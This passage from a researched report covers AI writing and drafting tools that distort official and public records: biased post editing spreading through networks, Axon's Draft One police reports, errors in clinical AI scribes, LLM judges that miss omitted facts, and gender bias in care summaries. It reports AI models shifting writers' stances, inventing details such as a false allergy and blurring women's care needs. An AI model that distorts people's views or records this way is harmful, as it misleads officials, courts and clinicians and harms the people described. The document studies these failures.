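A slight push on one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked what would happen if the same model edited the posts of many people who influence each other. They adapted a standard model of opinion in which everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's starting opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they always give that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to the opinions of the people they follow, where Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j. The new part is f, which turns the opinion someone holds into the one others see after the AI has edited their post.

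In the simplest version, the edit pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν, so that f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and people's influence balances out across the network, the final change in average opinion is

final shift = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × shift from a single round of editing.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5 and the AI pulls posts a fifth of the way towards 0.7 (m = 0.8). One round of editing moves the average post by 0.04. With stubbornness of 0.3, the average opinion eventually moves by about 0.064, because people drift towards the edited posts and then write new ones, which the AI also edits. With stubbornness of 0.6, it moves by only about 0.024, less than the single edit, so the network amplifies the bias only when people are fairly easy to influence.

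Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with edits based on Gemma's behavior. When 60% of users edited their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the effect of a single round. That was the highest figure across many settings, and it came from one of the more biased models.

These simulations used real connections but invented opinions and levels of stubbornness. The main simulations also assume that AI users have every post edited and publish every edit, that readers take the edited post as the writer's real view, and that no news or outside events intervene. They show how a bias could spread, but they don't measure how much opinion has moved on any real platform. In 2026, LinkedIn withdrew a button for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years.

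### Whether people catch the changes

Antell's site let people review the letter before sending it, and she caught the change. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well such review works. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.

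Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Across 20 such measures, the average difference was about 10 points when the model worked from only a rating or bullet points, and 5 to 6 when it had the full paragraph. So polishing still distorted readers' impressions, though less than drafting did.

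Most participants said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. In a second study, warning people that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. A 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. Röttger and colleagues had more success with software that picked the least distorting of several drafts, which cut the added extremity by 55%. But people then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the software, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to use it.

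People with more at stake might check more carefully than these volunteers did. A complete reversal is also much easier to spot than a more confident tone, so review is more likely to catch a reversal like the one in Antell's letter than the small shifts in the network model.

The effect of a single message was small. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most, and there was no detectable difference for those it had distorted least. But a distorted letter to an official can do damage without persuading anyone. If Bonta's staff were only counting letters for and against the lawsuit, they would have counted Antell's on the wrong side.

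### Whether the law covers it

The title of the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* is the researchers' legal conclusion. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues say the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act don't directly address the subtle ways that drafting, editing or explaining posts can shape opinion.

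The paper by Tsirtsis and colleagues gives the detailed argument. The AI Act requires developers to document and evaluate general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether they must test for edits that push opinions in one direction. The Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but that wouldn't cover a general writing tool. It also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A label disclosing AI help with Antell's letter would have been of limited use to Bonta anyway, because he still wouldn't have known from it which side she was on.

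The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count a biased edit as such a risk, and accept that researchers still need to show that these edits affect opinions or votes. They are predicting how courts will interpret broad terms, and better evidence of harm could prove them wrong. Their analysis covers only EU law, so it doesn't address whether a campaign in California may put a false memory and an opposite opinion above someone's name.

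## Police and safety incident reports

The people described in an incident report usually have no say in its wording, unlike Antell, who could refuse to send a letter she disagreed with. A police officer, nurse or site manager writes the first official account of what happened, and later decisions often rest on it. A prosecutor may use a police report to decide whether to charge someone, and a hospital may use an incident form to decide whether to retrain a nurse or change equipment. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth". In Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports spur states regulate emerging practice*, law professor Andrew Ferguson warns that an error or omission in a report could undermine a prosecution or justify a false arrest.

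Officers can use AI to polish a report they have written or to draft one from body camera audio. Nearly all the evidence about police reports concerns drafting. No one appears to have tested how polishing changes these reports, so the closest evidence comes from the experiments on essays and short messages.

A small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI products to draft reports, and a county prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). Officers in several New Jersey towns also use AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

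### How Draft One writes a report

The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The officer stops recording, and Axon's software uploads the audio and transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer chooses the recordings, the type of incident, the severity of any charge and a length, from about 200 to 800 words.
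3. The program suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model turns the transcript and notes into a narrative, normally in the first person.
5. The officer edits the narrative and types their name under a statement that it accurately represents their recollection.

The draft can include only what somebody said aloud or what the officer adds. If a man silently raises his hands, that won't appear in the transcript. Draft One marks gaps where it lacks information, and officers must deal with every gap before they can submit a report. Axon also advises officers to describe events aloud as they happen and to repeat what people tell them. This gives the model more information, but it also lets the officer's spoken interpretation of a scene shape the draft.

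Transcripts also contain mistakes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that errors can completely change a sentence's meaning, and that accuracy can depend on a person's accent or whether they are crying. Officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct such errors without replaying the recording, which takes time.

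In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report said that an officer had turned into a frog, because a body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department kept using AI but added more review. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which retells the story from FOX 13 News, points out that nobody would approve such a report. It gives a hypothetical error that would be much harder to catch, in which a draft says a suspect reached *into* his waistband when he actually reached *toward* it.

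People reviewing AI drafts catch some errors more reliably than others. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI-written descriptions of videos. Most of them restored a conspicuous instruction that was missing from one draft. But when a draft said to turn a piece of paper 45 degrees and the video showed 90, only one of 13 editors corrected it. Police officers have an advantage over these editors because they were at the event, but they may be reviewing the draft at the end of a long shift.

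Axon offers police departments several settings to make officers read drafts more carefully. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer read the draft, but not that they compared it with what happened.

Another Draft One setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40% of the words. Officers must therefore alter even an accurate draft, and because moving words around counts as a change, they can meet the requirement without correcting anything. By default, Draft One cannot be used for reports about felonies or arrests, but departments can remove that limit.

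When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its users can read transcripts and draft from them, but by default they can't play the recordings. They therefore can't check a transcript against the audio unless the administrator changes this setting.

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Jay Stanley (2026) of the civil liberties group ACLU argues that companies selling drafting software often sell other police technology and have an interest in how reports describe it. Axon, for example, also makes the Taser. A company could train its model to leave out a device's failure or describe its use favorably. Stanley's argument is about incentives, but it identifies a kind of omission that officers might miss because the rest of the report would be accurate.

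### What remains of the first draft

In July 2025, EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Axon said this was "by design". Once the officer closed the window, the only way to tell which words came from the model was to ask the officer.

Axon has since added a setting, off by default, that saves the first draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report and started editing. Draft One doesn't save the edited versions, but anyone with both the first draft and the final report can compare them.

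Draft One doesn't save the officer's typed or dictated notes either. Axon tells officers to think of these as an informal memo "for your eyes only" and says Draft One will polish them and work them into the narrative. This step is close to polishing an existing text. Suppose an officer types "I think he had something in his hand" and the draft reads "He was holding an object". A court could later obtain the draft, but the draft wouldn't show that the officer had been unsure. The log would show only that the officer had added notes.

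Axon (2025) describes summarizing officers' edits to Draft One narratives, removing personal details and keeping the results indefinitely. These summaries could help the company find common errors, but without names or places they can't help a defendant work out how a particular sentence got into a report.

### Whether AI produces better reports

In the first published comparison, *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 24 experts scored 113 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair was written with an AI drafting system and which without it. Nine of the 11 researchers worked for Axon, the company that built the system.

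The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), with no clear difference in completeness, neutrality or objectivity. The published scores did not include accuracy. A report can be coherent and use the right terms while describing the wrong event, so these scores do not indicate how many factual errors the reports contained.

In a later experiment, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial, without telling them which ones involved AI. According to Adams's summary in a post by the ACLU of Oregon, the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were less readable, and their overall quality was not reliably better. The supervisors rated them significantly lower for accuracy but were just as willing to approve them.

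The accuracy result is statistically fairly weak (p = 0.038). If AI made no difference, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. Reports written without AI scored better on all six measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same people gave all the ratings, so the measures aren't independent. Accuracy ratings also don't count wrong facts. The study gives some reason to suspect that Draft One makes reports less accurate, and no reason to think it makes them more accurate.

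The evidence on time is mixed too. Officers using Axon's system estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their writing time. But *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized department, found that AI did not make report writing faster. Anchorage's police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial for a similar reason. According to EFF, the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts used up time the software had saved. A department that saves a lot of time should therefore check whether its officers are reading the drafts closely.

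### How an error travels from a statement to a sentence

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) traces how a wrong detail can affect a case in the legal system of England and Wales long before anyone argues about it in court. In one example, police in Hertfordshire trialled a tool called ADA to write witness statements from interviews. One statement included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview.

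Suppose the police already have a suspect who fits that description. The invented sentence could then affect several decisions:

- **The charge.** Prosecutors ask whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction. A description that matches the suspect could turn a weak case into one that seems worth prosecuting.
- **The plea.** The defense lawyer reads the statement and may tell the suspect that the case is stronger than it is. The suspect may plead guilty as a result.
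- **The trial.** If the case is contested, the witness may say in court that she never described anyone. The defense can then use the difference to attack her credibility, although the software made the mistake.
- **The sentence.** After a guilty plea there is no trial to test the statement. The invented detail may pass into the police summary of the case, and the court may rely on that summary when it decides the punishment.

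A false description of hair is unlikely to change a defendant's sentence, but an invented threat or weapon could. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, so many statements are never questioned at trial.

If an AI-drafted police report leaves out a threat, prosecutors may choose a lesser charge or drop the case. Calder and colleagues note that a model's safeguards may remove swearing or offensive language, even though the exact words can help prove an offense. An officer's own words during an arrest can also matter if the person arrested is later accused of resisting the officer.

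Correcting an error doesn't always remove its effects. Calder and colleagues say the police should list the faulty draft among the material the prosecution has but isn't using. The defense could then suggest that the witness had changed her story. In Hertfordshire, police and prosecutors also had more work because they had to disclose every version. The force has since stopped using the tool.

Two officers' accounts of the same arrest often resemble each other, and an AI editing tool could also make their wording nearly identical. A defense lawyer could then suggest that the officers had colluded, even if they had only used the same software.

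Apart from the brown hair, these examples are mostly hypothetical, and Calder and colleagues don't estimate how often they occur. People also leave things out of statements when they don't use AI. Calder and colleagues suggest that using a tool may even make officers more alert to omissions.

### An immigration agent and ChatGPT

A general chatbot can also write a report from very little information. In November 2025, US federal judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion about immigration agents' use of force in the Chicago area. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT several images and a short sentence about an encounter, then asking it to compile a narrative for a report.

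Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents used ChatGPT to write their use-of-force reports, this further undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the footage. The footage she described showed one agent using ChatGPT this way, but it didn't establish how many others did or whether ChatGPT caused any particular false statement.

Here the model drafted from a short prompt, so the results for Draft One are weak evidence about this kind of drafting. Draft One has a transcript of the event, while a model given one sentence and a few pictures has to leave the narrative thin or fill it with plausible details. Use-of-force reports often depend on what the officer saw and feared just before acting, and neither a photograph nor a model can supply that.

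### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

Utah was the first US state to require police to disclose when reports are AI-written, and California followed in October 2025. The table compares the main rules in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, which SB 524 created.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
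| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | A set sentence about AI use and the name of every program used |
| Officer's confirmation | The author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report |
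| Record of use | No requirement | Who used the AI, and any video or audio behind the report |

California's law is stronger on evidence because a defense lawyer who obtains the first draft can check whether a doubtful sentence came from the model or was added later. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), from the research organization CNA, compares California's law with broader AI laws in Texas, Colorado and Utah, and singles it out for its direct focus on the integrity of police reports.

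But the law doesn't clearly cover using AI to polish a report that an officer wrote. Its definition of AI names systems that draft reports from camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an enhanced narrative, but not chatbots that edit a typed report. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* also interprets the law as limited to the listed kinds of drafting. Even if a court interpreted it more broadly, the law defines the "first draft" as the first text produced solely by AI, so the department would have to keep the chatbot's version but not the officer's own text, which is needed to see what the edit changed.

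Utah's wording is broader, covering any police record "created wholly or partially" with generative AI, which could include a polished report. Utah's Senate voted 28 to 0 for the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill that would have made departments publish which safeguards they use, such as planted errors or minimum changes. It exempted spelling and grammar tools as administrative aids that don't materially affect an investigation. That would be reasonable for a tool that only marks misspellings, but it is less safe for a language model, since Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument when asked to fix the grammar. The bill did not become law. FastDemocracy records that the House returned it to the Senate in March, and the 2025 rules remain.

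Complying with these laws also depends on software settings. A California department using Draft One must turn on draft retention. If it keeps reports longer than recordings, it must also avoid the option that deletes a draft with its recording. Draft One can add a disclosure automatically, but officers can delete it before submitting the report. Elsewhere, police may choose not to disclose at all. According to Ferguson's article in Policing Insight, departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had turned off default disclosures. California's law covers only state and local agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a federal immigration agent in Los Angeles.

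### Neutral wording without a missing actor

Hospitals, airlines and factories often ask staff to report accidents in factual, blame-free language because people who expect punishment may hide their mistakes. If they do, nobody fixes the faulty equipment or confusing label that caused them. Critics say this style can also protect the people and institutions responsible, especially when it produces sentences like "an error occurred". Both sides have a point, but they often have different edits in mind.

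Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of insulin. Here are three ways to report it, all invented:

| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Accusing | "Nurse Kaya carelessly gave Mr Lowe a massive overdose of insulin." |
| Neutral, with the actor named | "At 8.10 am Nurse Kaya gave Mr Lowe 50 units of insulin instead of 5." |
| Actor removed | "Mr Lowe experienced an insulin dosing incident." |

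The first sentence judges Kaya's care, though the writer may have no evidence for that judgment, and omits the dose. The second drops the judgment and gives the time and both amounts. The third also avoids blaming Kaya, but a reader can't tell whether Mr Lowe received too much insulin or too little, or whether a nurse, a pump or Mr Lowe gave it.

The second sentence is also the most useful for preventing another accident. An investigator who reads it can ask Kaya what she saw, while one who has only the third sentence doesn't know whom to ask. The investigator may learn from Kaya that someone wrote "5U" on the chart and that she read the U as a zero. The hospital could then ban the abbreviation.

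Supporters of blame-free language could object that naming Kaya still invites blame, even without the word "carelessly". The restaurant-fire experiments support this objection, because readers blamed Mrs Smith more when she was the subject of the sentence. But a writer can make the account fairer by adding the handwritten "5U" instead of removing the nurse. Such context has to come from someone who knows it. An editing assistant invents evidence if it adds a tired nurse or a busy ward on its own to make the report kinder.

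Reports can also protect people's identities without hiding what they did. "The day nurse gave Mr Lowe 50 units" leaves out the nurse's name but keeps the role and the action. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers, removes names before adding reports to its public database, but its analysts can first contact the person who filed the report if they need more information. A hospital could likewise keep the name in the original report and remove it from copies it shares more widely.

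A passive sentence can still name the actor, as in "Mr Lowe was given 50 units by Nurse Kaya". But sometimes the writer doesn't know who acted. A factory worker who finds a safety gate open can write "I found the gate open at 6 am", but naming the night supervisor as responsible would turn a guess into an accusation.

Suppose a police report says "Officer Hale brutally beat the man" and an AI assistant is asked to make the sentence neutral. It could return "Officer Hale struck the man twice on the leg with a baton," which replaces the judgment with a description of the act. It could also return "Force was used to gain compliance," which leaves out the officer, the baton and the number of blows, and adds a purpose that the man or a witness might dispute.

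## Facts left out of clinical and care notes

Doctors and social workers now use AI to write records about the people they look after. An *AI scribe* turns the audio of a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to check and sign, and other tools summarise long case files. Their error rates don't apply to a complaint that someone asks an assistant to polish, because drafting and summarising are different tasks from editing. But researchers have counted omissions more carefully in health and care than in other official records, and their experiments help explain why a missing fact is harder to catch than an invented one.

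### Errors in three AI scribes

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026. In 57 of them, British clinicians spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565.

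The researchers used language models to look for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately checked each remaining error against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements.

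Only 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Different searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings probably represent about 265 separate errors. The table gives some examples.

| In the consultation | In the scribe's note |
|---|---|
| The doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis |
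| The doctor told the patient to stay off work until the problem was sorted out | Nothing about work |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | A definite aspirin allergy |
| The patient still had to book a heart tracing | A heart tracing done in the clinic that day |
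| A doctor on the phone explained that they couldn't examine the patient | A physical examination that described the rash |

The invented allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The missing advice about work could matter to a patient whose employer later questions their time off.

The scribes didn't have the patients' records, which would normally supply names and other personal details. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

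Two clinicians also checked samples of the findings. One, a member of the research team, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was independent, upheld all 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone points out a possible error.

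At least one verified omission appeared in 15.4% of the notes (12.0 to 19.0). Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18%. Both figures are shares of notes, so they can be compared, but the methods differed so much that the similarity could be a coincidence.

### Why error rates are hard to compare

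Many other published figures use a different unit. Suppose a scribe writes notes for ten consultations, each 100 sentences long. It leaves out four important facts from one consultation, each of which took up one sentence, and makes no other mistakes. All of these figures would then be correct:

- 10% of the notes contain an omission.
- The notes omit important facts from 0.4% of the sentences in the transcripts.
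- There are 0.4 errors per case.
- Omissions make up 100% of the errors.

Among the studies that Fox and colleagues review, one reports omissions for 3.45% of transcript sentences and another reports 23.6 errors per case. In three audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In Fox and colleagues' own study, omissions made up 23.1% of errors, but this doesn't mean that the three scribes in that study omitted less.

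The number of errors confirmed depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the same possible errors in about a fifth of the notes under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction, which was to reject any it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the notes, compared with 27.8% for Claude Opus 5.

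Neither instruction gives the true rate. NHS England tells organisations that adopt an AI scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but a hospital can't interpret that number unless it knows how the supplier counted them.

Under the strict instruction, the models confirmed 24.6% of the possible inventions but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for an invented fact, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected a quarter because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This rule is reasonable for a reviewer who reads every line, but a doctor who checks only the allergy list would miss an allergy mentioned under another heading.

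### Nothing in the note to check

Facts left out of a note are harder to check than facts included in it, because nothing in the note points to them. A reviewer can search the transcript for an aspirin allergy that the note lists, but to find a penicillin allergy that it omits, they have to go through the transcript and decide which of the things people said should have gone into the note. Most of them shouldn't have, because a good note is much shorter than the conversation.

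Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this affects *LLM judges*, language models that decide whether a text is acceptable. The researchers listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a note until it matched them. They then made copies with one planted error each, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in 202.

Clinical notes repeat facts, which made it hard to remove one completely. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, so they deliberately left a fragment or a second mention of the fact in some of the final copies.

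A model from OpenAI's GPT family, used as a judge, then rated the flawed and clean versions of each note. Its score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed version lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

A real clinic has no complete copy of the note to compare with. When the best of the eight judges was given one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the notes without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

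The researchers tried five kinds of remedy. The table shows how each changed the score for omissions.

| Remedy | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is complete as well as accurate | Up by 0.05 on average |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Up by 0.05 on average |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Up by 0.04 on average |
| Change the wording of a judge the researchers already used in their own work | From 0.52 to 0.56 at best |
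| Let a program rewrite the instructions and keep the versions that scored better | No reliable gain on new consultations |

None of these made the judge usable on single notes, and some mainly made it flag more notes overall. For example, the judges that answered yes or no on completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the perfect ones. The original instructions for the judge in the fourth row included "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, and the small gain came only from telling the judge to report omissions.

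The way language models work may also be a cause. In AbsenceBench, the 2025 test that Fox and colleagues build on, Fu and colleagues argue that a model processes text by relating its parts to one another, and a gap gives it nothing to relate to. The models they tested found missing passages more easily when a marker showed where each gap was. Someone checking a real note can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

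### Turning a gap into a question

The method that worked was to list the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. A model can answer a specific question such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" by checking the note, whereas "Is anything missing?" is open-ended.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method:

| | Several steps | One request |
|---|---|---|
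| How it works | One model lists the facts without seeing the note, and separate steps grade and check them | One model lists and checks the facts in a single answer, with room to reason |
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes without an omission that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the user gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single request costs about five cents a note, roughly a tenth of the other version's price when each consultation has one note. But even at the better detection rate, nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission went unflagged. Both versions did especially badly when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single request flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the other version flagged none.

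The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result for omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Checking each fact separately gave 0.786. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a single overall score.

In the main tests, the judge had to answer without reasoning first, to match the cost and speed that companies usually accept. With a large allowance for reasoning, the same ordinary judge improved to 0.670. It also got better at spotting added facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close. A judge from Google's Gemini family had a similar gap, although one version flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of the others. The exact figures therefore depend on the model, and the settings from these tests had to be readjusted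 before they worked on notes from real scribes.

Human reviewers don't seem to have the same weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison is rough because messages are shorter and simpler than consultation notes, and no one has given physicians the same notes as the LLM judges.

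Even so, the physicians missed most of the errors of both kinds. This is concerning because Great Britain's decision not to count scribes that summarise consultations as medical devices relies on a clinician reviewing each note.

### Summaries that differed for men and women

Omissions can also follow a pattern that isn't visible in a single record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this at the London School of Economics with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's care needs. Llama 3 made a copy of each record that switched the person's gender, such as from "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", and kept everything else the same. Rickman left out records that wouldn't make sense after the switch, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

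Four small models then summarised both versions of every record at six lengths. Two were from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) and two were from 2019 (BART and T5). Both versions in each pair contained the same facts, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Its summaries of men's records used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. These are some of Gemma's summaries of matching records:

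| The man's summary | The woman's summary |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had a fall and "subsequent health complications" |
| Had "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | Has a "current situation" and "healthcare needs" |
| Has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | Is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

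Gemma had mostly left out or blurred the women's conditions, rather than inventing illnesses for the men. To check for invented illnesses, Rickman searched more than 29,000 summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones.

Any one pair of summaries could differ by chance, so the evidence is the pattern across thousands of them. The same pattern appeared in about 400 made-up records. But the models are now old and small, and the records were at most 500 words long. Llama 3 also prepared the texts, which may have made it easier for that model to treat the two versions alike.

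Rickman didn't test whether care managers would act differently on these summaries. Some probably would, because councils in England allocate care according to need, and a fractured neck suggests more need than a "current situation". A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her file might find every sentence true and have no way to know how the model would have described a man.

### Time saved, and what people leave out

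*Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes research that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, carried out with staff from 17 British local authorities. Most of those who took part were enthusiastic about AI notes, with good reason, since social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support.

Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, describes its 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a 2026 webinar. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent writing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several said they could pay more attention to people in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

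Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in the Scottish region of Dumfries and Galloway, said at the same webinar that a pilot had saved staff up to nine hours a week. He also said the records had become more detailed, which matters to adults who later ask to read what social workers wrote about their childhood. Morgan is a manager describing a tool he chose, and more detailed records can still contain mistakes, but they could well include facts that a tired social worker would have left out.

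The interviews also turned up serious errors, including false reports that someone was having suicidal thoughts, which Parker says social workers had caught. Some spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that inaccurate records could lead to wrong decisions about people's care and to professional or legal consequences for social workers. Parker adds that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain mistake. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because social workers could only describe the errors they had noticed.

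People leave things out of notes too. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American ones 7.1. In the British notes, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions were surely sensible, because clinicians don't need to record everything a patient mentions. The researchers also counted these discrepancies differently from the errors in the three scribes' notes, so the figures don't show which notes are better.

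Direct comparisons of AI and human notes are rare, and AI notes did worse in those that Fox and colleagues cite. A scribe company's own study found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In another study, raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases and scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. However, people taking notes for a study may be more careful than a doctor at the end of a long clinic. Parker accepts that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own.

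Adding video is a simpler way to prevent some omissions than improving the language model. In a simulated study of medication histories, also cited by Fox and colleagues, scribes that had video as well as sound made almost no omission errors. An audio-only scribe, like Draft One, misses anything that isn't said aloud, such as the name on a box of tablets that a patient holds up.

Whether AI improves the records may depend on what employers do with the time it saves. Morgan said his council had not used it to cut costs, but that some other areas had seen a chance to give social workers more cases. Parker argues that employers should set aside some of the saved time for checking. Often only the social worker who remembers the visit can notice that something is missing, and a larger caseload would leave them less time to look.

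## Witness statements in court

Care notes and police reports are mostly one person's account of another, but a witness statement is a person's own account, and a court can question whoever signed it. In most English civil trials, a statement the witness wrote beforehand now normally replaces their spoken account. The other side's lawyer then goes straight to cross-examination, asking questions to test the statement.

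When an AI tool has reworded a witness's statement, the lawyer questions the witness about sentences they didn't write. Suppose a man types "I think the driver was on his phone" and signs a polished version that reads "the driver was using his phone". If he defends that sentence in court, he gives the judge stronger evidence than he has. If he goes back to "I think", he looks unreliable, although his first version was accurate.

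### What Practice Direction 57AC requires

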